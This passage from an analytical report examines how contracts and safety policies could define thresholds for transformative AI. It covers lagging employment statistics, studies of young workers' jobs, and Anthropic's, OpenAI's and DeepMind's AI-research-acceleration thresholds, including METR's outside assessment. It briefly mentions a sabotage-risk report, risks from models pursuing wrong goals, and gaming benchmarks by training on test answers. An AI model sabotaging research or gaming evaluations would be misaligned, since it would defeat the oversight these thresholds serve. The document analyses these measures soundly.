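The best argument for waiting for employment, growth and profit figures is that they measure the harm or gain that the commitment is about. A retraining fund exists because people lose jobs, and a test score of 90% doesn't show whether they have. These figures also reflect factors that tests leave out. If AI does well on tests but needs so much checking that no bank relies on it, banks will keep their analysts and the fund, rightly, won't pay out.

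Outcomes are also hard to fake, because a developer can train a system on tasks that resemble a test but has little influence over the unemployment rate. This depends on statistical offices being honest. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) warns of a rising risk of political tampering with the American offices.

### What each statistic would show

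The table gives the usual timing of the US figures.

| Statistic | What it would show | First figure | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and pay by occupation | Which work employers pay fewer people to do, or pay less for | Yearly, about 11 months after the reference month | Each release reuses older answers |
| Total employment | Whether there are fewer jobs overall | Monthly, about a week after the month ends | Twice within two months, then yearly |
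| Wages across the economy | Whether labour is getting cheaper | Quarterly, after about a month | Small |
| Productivity and labour's share of income | Whether each hour of work produces more, and whether workers get the proceeds | Quarterly, after five or six weeks | Frequent |
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | Whether the economy is growing unusually fast | Quarterly, after about a month | Twice within two months, then yearly |
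| Company revenue and profit | What customers pay for AI, and what is left after costs | Quarterly for listed companies, after one or two months | Rare |

Revisions to economic data can change whether a threshold has been met, so a commitment has to specify which release counts. In September 2025 US statisticians estimated that their count of jobs for March 2025 had been too high by 911,000, or 0.6%. The most complete count, from employers' records, takes about five months, and Berger notes that it can lead to "revisions to revisions". The first estimate of quarterly GDP growth, expressed as an annual rate, eventually changes by more than a percentage point on average.

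Average pay can rise even as AI reduces the number of jobs. Suppose a bank has four junior analysts on $60,000 and six senior ones on $110,000, an average of $90,000. If AI takes over some junior work and the bank doesn't replace two juniors who leave, the average rises to $97,500, although nobody got a raise.

Labour's share of income has a similar weakness. In the three-group economy with fixed proportions, spending shifted towards the tasks people still did, so a clause triggered by labour's share falling below half would not take effect. The share can also fall for reasons other than AI, as it did in the United States in the 2000s, long before language models.

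Productivity may take years to respond, because firms first spend time retraining staff and reorganising work. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

Sustained worldwide growth at a threshold such as the 10% in one of the definitions METR lists would be strong evidence of transformation. Growth that high in a single country or quarter is much weaker evidence. Ireland's GDP rose by about 25% in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved intellectual property and other assets there. US GDP grew at an annual rate of about 35% in the third quarter of 2020 as businesses reopened after the first pandemic shutdowns. AI could also do most of today's work without growth ever reaching 10%, if bottlenecks hold the economy back.

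Revenue figures are available quickly and auditors check them, but revenue depends on price as much as on the amount of work AI does. Half of the US wage bill is a little over $5 trillion a year. If AI did that work for a tenth of the wages, its sellers would take in about $515 billion a year, and at a hundredth of the wages only $52 billion. Revenue therefore becomes a poorer measure of how much work AI does as AI gets better and cheaper. It also includes money from advertising and entertainment. Profit takes longer to appear than revenue, since a developer that spends everything it earns on new data centres may report none for years.

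### Three delays

Statistics can show that AI has replaced workers only after firms adopt a system that can do the work, employment changes as a result, and statisticians publish the new figures.

There can be a long delay between AI becoming able to do a task and people using it for that task. Even in computing occupations, Claude's observed usage in 2026 covered only about a third of the tasks rated feasible three years earlier.

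The delay between firms adopting AI and employment changing depends on how firms cut jobs. Many stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. If 10% of an occupation's workers leave each year and nobody replaces them, it takes almost three years for the occupation to shrink by a quarter.

The delay before a change appears in published figures is easy to underestimate. The main US source on employment and pay by occupation is a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of about 1.1 million workplaces. BLS contacts about a sixth of them every six months, so each year's estimates combine answers from three years. According to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, the May 2024 estimates used answers going back to November 2021. On the same schedule, the May 2025 estimates go back to November 2022, when workplaces reported on a payroll from before ChatGPT's release.

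Suppose a government promises to fund retraining once this survey shows that employment of credit analysts has fallen by a quarter. In the timeline below, employment starts at 100 and falls by 12.5 a year once banks stop replacing analysts who leave. The last column is a simple average of the six rounds of answers in the newest published estimates.

| Date | Event | Actual employment | Newest published figure |
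|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | AI becomes able to do most of the analysts' work | 100 | 100 |
| January 2029 | After two years of trials and legal checks, banks put it to use | 100 | 100 |
| January 2031 | Employment has fallen by a quarter | 75 | 99 |
| April 2032 | BLS publishes its estimates for May 2031 | 59 | 86 |
| April 2033 | BLS publishes its estimates for May 2032 | 47 | 74 |

The fund opens more than six years after AI becomes able to do the work. By then, more than half of the jobs are gone. For comparison, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months.

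BLS uses a model to bring older answers up to date instead of simply averaging them with newer ones, so its estimates might show part of the fall sooner. But it samples the largest employers only once every three years, to spare them paperwork. If a big bank answered in November 2029, its staffing from that month would stay in the estimates until BLS published those for May 2033, probably in spring 2034. California's labour agency, the EDD, says on its *OEWS Wages* page that it does not encourage people to compare one period with another, but a clause about a fall in employment requires that comparison.

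Some sources are faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and AI exposure every month, using payroll records. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job losses in California.

These sources shorten only the last delay, and figures published quickly can be erratic. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reported that the gap in job postings between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September. A 35% threshold would have been met in July but not in September. The parties could require the gap to stay above the threshold for a year, but that would bring back much of the delay.

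### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI may already be affecting employment comes from the records of ADP, the largest US payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's 2023 ratings of their exposure to AI, and compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with June 2026.

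| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All | +6% |
| All in the most exposed group | +4% |
| Aged 22–25 in the two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25 in the three least exposed groups | +10% |

Employment among young workers in exposed occupations fell from 100 to 89. That is 19% below the 110 it would have reached if they had kept pace with other young workers. Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

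The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks rather than to help with them. This supports an AI explanation, because it's harder to see why a general slowdown in hiring would be concentrated in those occupations.

But the size of the gap depends heavily on the method. These figures all compare young workers in more and less exposed occupations:

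| Data and method | Gap |
|---|---|
| ADP to July 2025, adjusted for changes at each firm | 13% |
| ADP to July 2025, simple comparison | 15% |
| ADP to June 2026, simple comparison | 19% |
| ADP to June 2026, most against least exposed group | 18 points |
| The same, adjusted for education | 9 points |
| ADP, 2022 to 2024, most against least exposed group | 13 points |
| National survey, 2022 to 2024, same groups | 2 points |

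The headline method changed between versions. The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 16% decline after adjusting for changes at each firm, but those estimates proved sensitive to later improvements in the data, and the 2026 version leads with the simple comparison. Such changes are normal in research, but the parties to a contract that referred to "the Stanford figure" would have argued over which figure applied.

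It isn't clear from the data whether to adjust for education. AI may be especially good at knowledge that people learn from books, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their studies, the adjustment removes an effect that has nothing to do with AI.

The difference between ADP and the national survey is more worrying for generalising. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree mostly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. ADP's clients also tend to be larger firms, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small companies outside the sample.

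### Why other careful studies find less

Several other studies find little or no effect. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab looked at the mix of occupations across the whole labour market, on the assumption that automation on a large scale would change it. The usual measure is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |pⱼ(t) − pⱼ(0)|

Here pⱼ is the share of workers in occupation j, at the start (0) and at a later date (t). If 3% of all workers move from office jobs to care jobs and nothing else changes, D is 3%.

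The Yale Budget Lab team found broad stability in the US labor market over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to an account published by Brookings. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) quotes the team's finding that the mix of jobs was changing a little faster than in the past, but had begun to do so before AI was widespread at work. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes a later update with much the same result.

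The Yale and Stanford results are compatible because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers is at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. An index for the whole labour market would barely change, even if the fall is serious for people looking for their first job.

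In a March 2026 study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers whose occupations had the highest observed AI usage with unemployment among the 30% whose occupations had none. The gap between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, enough to reveal a doubling of unemployment in the high-usage group from 3% to 6%.

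They did find that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a new job in an exposed occupation than in 2022. The result was only just statistically significant, but it fits the Stanford finding about hiring. Unemployment figures can miss this effect because a graduate who can't find a first job and goes back to university isn't counted as unemployed.

More recent results still conflict. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey up to August 2026. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates that summer compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but it still hadn't risen significantly.

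In the same month, the Census Bureau released *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), which found that the new graduates most exposed to AI started their careers with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, so the average could hide a sharp fall for a few subjects. Their measure also counts a computer science graduate who works in a café as employed.

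The household survey also has a much smaller sample, with about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month, while the ADP sample has at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25 alone. "No significant increase" in the household survey may only mean that its sample was too small to detect one.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a report from the investment firm Apollo, found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in exposed occupations after 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found the opposite pattern, with changes in employment but very little change in base pay. The decline in wage growth is hard to attribute to AI because it was largest among low-paid service workers (24.3%) and absent among top earners. Pay for low-wage service work had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so a return to normal might explain much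 of the decline.

French evidence is closer to Stanford's. In *Generative AI*, which the Banque de France published in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. They also found that fewer contracts were ending and that total employment at firms that used AI intensively was about the same as elsewhere.

On balance, the studies make it fairly likely that entry-level hiring has slowed in occupations exposed to AI, and unlikely that AI had displaced large numbers of workers by mid-2026. It is much less certain how much of the slowdown AI caused.

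### Interest rates and other suspects

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and a firm that stops expanding needs fewer beginners. When the first Stanford results appeared in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates for the decline, according to Fortune (2026), while others pointed to causes in the technology industry.

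When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation usually responds to interest rates, the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI only fell from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The gap also kept growing after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture what happened to office workers in 2022.

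The pandemic also makes the employment figures harder to interpret. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. AI is one possible explanation for the other 17, but the gap began to grow soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have had AI doing much entry-level work. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do that work later.

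Remote work is another possible explanation, since managers may prefer not to train beginners over video calls. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP data, and the link remained. Occupations that suit remote work also tend to suit AI, so the two effects are hard to separate with any data.

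Researchers can report a range, but a clause either takes effect or doesn't. Suppose a clause takes effect when AI exposure has reduced young people's employment by 15%. The unadjusted Stanford estimate is 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 25%. The estimate adjusted for education is 9%, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 20%. Both intervals include 15%, so each side could hire an economist who honestly supported its case. The outcome might then depend on which side had the burden of proof.

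The parties could instead write that the clause takes effect if employment in the listed occupations falls by 15% for any reason. This is much easier to judge, but an ordinary recession could then trigger a promise about AI. Insurers call this kind of mismatch basis risk. It would probably be acceptable for a retraining fund, since people who lose their jobs in a recession need help too, but a developer that had to give up its profits would object.

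Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations removes some of this risk, because a recession tends to affect both. But it requires workers whom AI hasn't affected. Massenkoff and McCrory say that if unemployment rose equally for everyone, they would not attribute the rise to AI. The comparison therefore works best while AI affects a minority of jobs, and becomes less reliable as AI gets closer to doing "most economically valuable work".

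Very large effects would be easier to attribute. The pandemic's effect on unemployment in spring 2020 was obvious without careful statistics. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that if every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. If that happened without a financial crisis or a pandemic, few people would doubt that AI was the cause. But a clause triggered only by such clear evidence would take effect too late to help anyone prepare.

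### Systems that never leave the company

Employment, growth and profit figures might not show the arrival of transformative AI at all if a developer kept its best system for internal use. The developer might do this because the system was dangerous, because rivals could copy it, or because its own researchers had a better use for it than customers did.

Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees builds a system that outperforms people at most desk work and uses it only for its own research. Even if the developer dismissed everyone, employment would fall by only about 0.003% of the US workforce. More likely, the developer would keep hiring and no occupation would shrink.

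The developer's accounts might not reveal the system either, because an unreleased product brings in no revenue. If computing power were scarce, the developer might divert some from paying customers to run the system, so its revenue could fall just as its technology became far more powerful.

GDP could also move in the wrong direction. When a company does research for its own use, statisticians count it as investment and usually value it at what it cost. If AI did research for $200 million that had previously cost $2 billion in salaries, measured investment would fall by $1.8 billion, even if the results were just as good.

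The effects would reach the statistics eventually, when the developer sold what the system had invented. That may be soon enough for a profit-sharing promise, because there would be nothing to share before then. But the risk that a safety promise addresses begins when the system starts running, so that promise would need evidence from inside the company, such as tests of unreleased systems or records of how much of the developer's research was being done by AI.

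## Thresholds set on one occupation, AI research

An AI developer can observe its own work more closely than any other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that describes dangerous abilities AI might gain and the precautions the company plans for each. All three have set thresholds for how much AI research AI systems can do, or how much they speed it up. These are labour measures like the Charter's, but for a single occupation.

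### Why AI research

AI researchers are so few that AI could take over all their work without visibly raising an economy-wide task share. Developers chose this occupation because a system that is good at AI research helps to build a better system, which may then do the research better still. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which this feedback compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

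Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields where very fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because the work suits current AI and is easier to assess than work in the other fields. Another reason is that faster AI research could make all the other dangers in the policy, such as help with biological weapons, develop very quickly.

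Suppose a developer needs 18 months to build security good enough for its future models. If AI progress doubles in speed, its models will advance as far in those 18 months as they would have in three years at the old pace. A threshold that detects the speedup early is therefore more useful than one that measures it exactly.

### From a junior researcher to a doubled pace

In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic split an earlier threshold into two levels. AI would reach the lower level when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher level required "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling means growth in computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The split let Anthropic attach different safeguards to two events that might happen years apart.

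The lower level soon became hard to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had reached the level, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and how it had reduced them. It chose to publish a report on sabotage risk anyway. As with Amazon's early payment to OpenAI, Anthropic did much of what the threshold would have required without a finding that it had been met.

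Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the junior researcher threshold with a test of whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Nobody had to decide whether a model could hold a particular job. But readers noticed that the wording could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace.

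Those two readings differ much more than they seem to. The policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means making two years of gains in one, which is an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold that year, as much as they would in three years at the old pace.

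Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this requires of researchers. Better algorithms come from people's work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, a simple formula is

v = √(L × K)

- v is the speed at which algorithms improve, compared with before.
- L is the amount of research work done, compared with before.
- K is the computing power available for experiments, compared with its old trend.

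If K stays the same, tripling v takes nine times as much work. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, gives a range of four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Under the rejected reading, the same formula gives v = √2 = 1.41 when researchers' productivity doubles, so algorithms improve 4.7-fold instead of threefold and the year's total gain is about 14-fold instead of ninefold. That is only about 20% faster than the old pace. Computing power limits the total here, just as the tasks AI can't speed up limit it in the economy-wide growth formula.

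Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her estimate. Such reports are weak evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked, in its argument, how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

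### The version now in force

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. AI can meet its threshold in either of two ways:

- **Replacement:** models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled pace of progress in AI's overall capabilities. Automated research or engineering must plausibly explain much of that doubling, and progress must seem likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

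The replacement condition covers parts of a research staff's work that a test of one junior employee would miss, such as choosing which experiments to run, noticing colleagues' mistakes and deciding when to abandon an idea.

The acceleration condition no longer uses 2018–2024 as its baseline. Anthropic now compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration that seemed to begin with the release of reasoning models in 2024. Under the old baseline, a breakthrough of that kind could have brought Anthropic much closer to the threshold even if people had done all the research. The requirement about causes also reduces this basis risk, since hiring more staff or buying more chips can speed up progress too.

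In exchange, Anthropic has to make more judgments. It must decide when AI's help became "significant" and estimate how fast research would be going without it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set thresholds for the same occupation, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026), so the table gives the date of each wording.

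| Company and date | Condition | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A worker |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers | A team |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A past rate of progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" level | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, relative to 2024 | A worker |
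| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" level | An AI agent is better than human research scientists | A worker |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" level | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A past rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | A team |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Use of AI has sped up progress substantially compared with the past | A past rate of progress |

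OpenAI's "High" level measures how much a model helps researchers, who stay and each gain the equivalent of an assistant, while the other comparisons with a worker or a team measure the model's own ability. OpenAI called the superhuman research agent a leading indicator and the shorter time between model generations a lagging one, since faster improvement can be seen only after models have improved.

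The levels also differ. Anthropic requires twice the old pace, OpenAI five times, and Google DeepMind gives no number. However, OpenAI had attached a harsher consequence to its "Critical" level, at which it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

### November 2026

On 5 November METR published the most detailed outside measurement of any of these thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They studied test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

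METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

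Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could still support the argument that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding more unreleased internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9 and made that argument untenable.

METR also had to judge the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could speed up other developers. METR added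 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own statements changed quickly that autumn:

| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | AI speeds up progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (public risk report) |
| 26 October | It may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards (share prospectus) |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before (first amendment) |
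| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain (document released with the model) |
| 10 November | It has met the threshold (second amendment) |

Anthropic based the final statement on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, and said explicitly that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this can be consistent with the previous day's statement, because the earlier statement concerns a single model and the final one concerns where the company's research is heading.

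The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before the evidence is complete. This is useful because much of that evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", according to the prospectus. But a forecast is harder to dispute than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts but couldn't publish them.

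Declaring the threshold met also had few immediate effects. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications". Its plans for this threshold include ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and risk reports with outside review. It had launched the security projects by April, months before the declaration. The policy also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic has treated these as recommendations since version 3.0. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might determine the pace of development.

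Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately promised that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait applies to each such model whether or not the threshold has been met. Häggström (2026) called the promise hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

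### Whether the pace had really doubled

Even people who accepted METR's figures disagreed about the threshold, partly because of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". A threshold at exactly two makes the gap between 1.97 and 2 look decisive, though it is trivial beside a range of 1.3 to 3.

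METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra read METR's report in November and thought the threshold had been crossed.

The wording of the baseline allows such disagreement. Suppose the pace has doubled and, as METR guessed, 80% of the increase comes from AI. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.2 times the old one. Cotra compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI was contributing much, and by that comparison doubling is enough. But the policy also requires double the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If that is 1.2 times the old pace, the threshold is 2.4 times the old pace, and doubling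 is not enough.

If AI was already contributing significantly in 2025, the baseline METR chose is too fast and the true acceleration is larger than estimated. Anthropic said in August that it was fairly confident other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The first would count against a doubling, while the second would make the 1.4 less relevant to whether there was one.

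METR's estimate is also narrower than the threshold in Anthropic's policy, because it covers well-specified tasks and the threshold refers to AI capabilities in aggregate. Epoch AI similarly cautioned about its own results that tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have sped up as much.

### Compared with an economy-wide threshold

Despite these disputes, measuring one occupation at one company avoids much of the work that a task share requires. Nobody has to list 19,000 tasks, decide how to weight a nurse's hour relative to a lawyer's, or guess how many firms will adopt a system. Anthropic employs the researchers, owns the models and keeps records of both. It can also observe systems it has not released, which national statistics would miss.

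The delay is also much shorter. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published a week later, while the main US figures on employment by occupation take almost a year to appear. Anthropic admitted that it recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards, so even a company with all the data can be late, but probably by months rather than years.

An economy-wide task share would be easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can download O\*NET and the wage figures, repeat the calculation and argue about the result. For the AI research threshold, Anthropic writes the condition, holds the evidence and decides whether the condition has been met. The policy calls for at least one outside expert to review the company's risk reports, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, has had to approve the reviewers. METR's work shows that outside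 reviewers can reach a different conclusion from the company. But readers still have to trust METR, because the strongest evidence stays private.

The baseline may also become harder to establish over time. A contract about accountants can use their speed in a base year as a fixed baseline. Anthropic's threshold instead depends on how fast AI research would be going today without AI. As researchers hand more of their work to AI, they will have fewer projects left from which to estimate that speed.

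## How a threshold can be gamed and what prevents it

When payments depend on a threshold, each side has a reason to influence the result. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, each day of delay would have been worth about $27 million to Microsoft, enough to pay for many lawyers, economists and test runs.

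### Who gains from an early or a late verdict

| Party | Why it might want an early verdict | Why it might want a late one |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its payments to a partner end, or an investor has to hand over money | It has to share profits, pause or tighten security |
| Investor | The developer it owns part of keeps more revenue | It has to put in more money, or loses its right to further returns |
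| Licensee | Its own payments to the developer end | It loses access to the technology |
| Regulator | It gains powers, or avoids blame for acting too late | It has to find money for a support scheme |
| Workers | Retraining or income support begins | Employers may treat the verdict as a reason to cut jobs |

*OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article about the October 2025 deal, describes how OpenAI had stood to gain from declaring AGI as soon as possible, to regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had stood to gain from slowing the process down. But a company's preferred date depends on what the declaration triggers. If declaring AGI had required OpenAI to share its profits, the company would have had reason to delay the declaration as long as possible.

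Small changes in the ratings can change the verdict. In the economy of care workers, office workers and professionals, lowering the professionals' rating from 60% to 50% reduces the wage-weighted task share from 53.7% to 49.1%, which is below half. Lowering all three ratings by 7% of their value (the office workers' from 80% to 74.4%, for example) also brings the share just under half. Honest raters disagree by more than that, so it would be very hard to prove that anyone had lowered the ratings on purpose.

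### Choices made before the test

The first five opportunities to move the result come before anyone tests a system.

| Choice | How to push the result | Safeguard | How well it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Claim afterwards that "humans" meant top experts, or the average adult | Name the comparison group and attach examples that would pass and fail | Well for cases that resemble the examples |
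| Task list | Leave out tasks that AI does badly, or well | Attach a dated copy of the full list | Well, though the list goes out of date |
| Rater | Pick a person or model known for high or low ratings | Take the median of several raters and test doubtful tasks | Partly, because raters can share an error |
| Credit for unfinished software | Count planned products as if they already worked | Count only software that a tester can run | Almost completely |
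| Weights | Switch between hours, wages and whole jobs | Fix the formula and attach the base-year figures | Almost completely |

The easiest way to game a threshold is to leave its wording open until later. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. This is harmless for a research goal, but in a contract it would let the developer write the condition after seeing what its system could do.

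Other industries have learned to avoid this. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares this problem to catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what their bond covered. The market has since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs similarly tie later payments to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

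Measuring a task share requires judgment, whereas an anemometer can measure wind directly. The drug example is closer because approval is also a judgment, but an agency that neither side controls makes that decision and would have to make it anyway. No agency yet makes such a judgment about how much work AI can do.

The safeguards in the table work best if neither side knows at signing which choices will help it. A developer may well know, because it has tested systems it hasn't released. If its next model is excellent at spreadsheets, the developer will care a lot about how many spreadsheet tasks are on the list. The parties can reduce this advantage by using a list and weights that somebody else published for another purpose, such as O\*NET and the government's pay figures.

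### Choosing the graders

Once testing begins, a party can try to choose sympathetic graders. If a third of the graders always preferred the AI's version, a system with a true score of 40% would score 60%.

The tester can draw graders at random from a large pool, hide which work the AI produced, and include some pairs with a known ranking to catch graders who always favour one side. This works fairly well, though experts sometimes recognise AI's style, as they did in GDPval. Replacing the graders with an AI judge would remove their personal loyalties, but Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

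### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when a government relies on them for control. Goodhart's law, as people now use the term, is that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target, which can happen even when everyone is honest.

Suppose a test covers only documents and spreadsheets, which make up a quarter of the tasks in some kind of work, and AI passes 60% of tasks of every type. Customers want better documents and spreadsheets, so the developer concentrates on those. The AI's pass rate rises to 85% on them and 65% on everything else. The test result is now 85%, but the pass rate across all the work is 70%, even though nobody has cheated and the improvement in documents and spreadsheets is real.

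A developer could also score 85% by training its system on the test's answers, even if the system passed only 60% of new document tasks. Testing it on fresh tasks of the same type would expose this manipulation. Detecting the unintended drift in the first case would require a sample drawn from all the work, because that system really would pass 85% of new document tasks.

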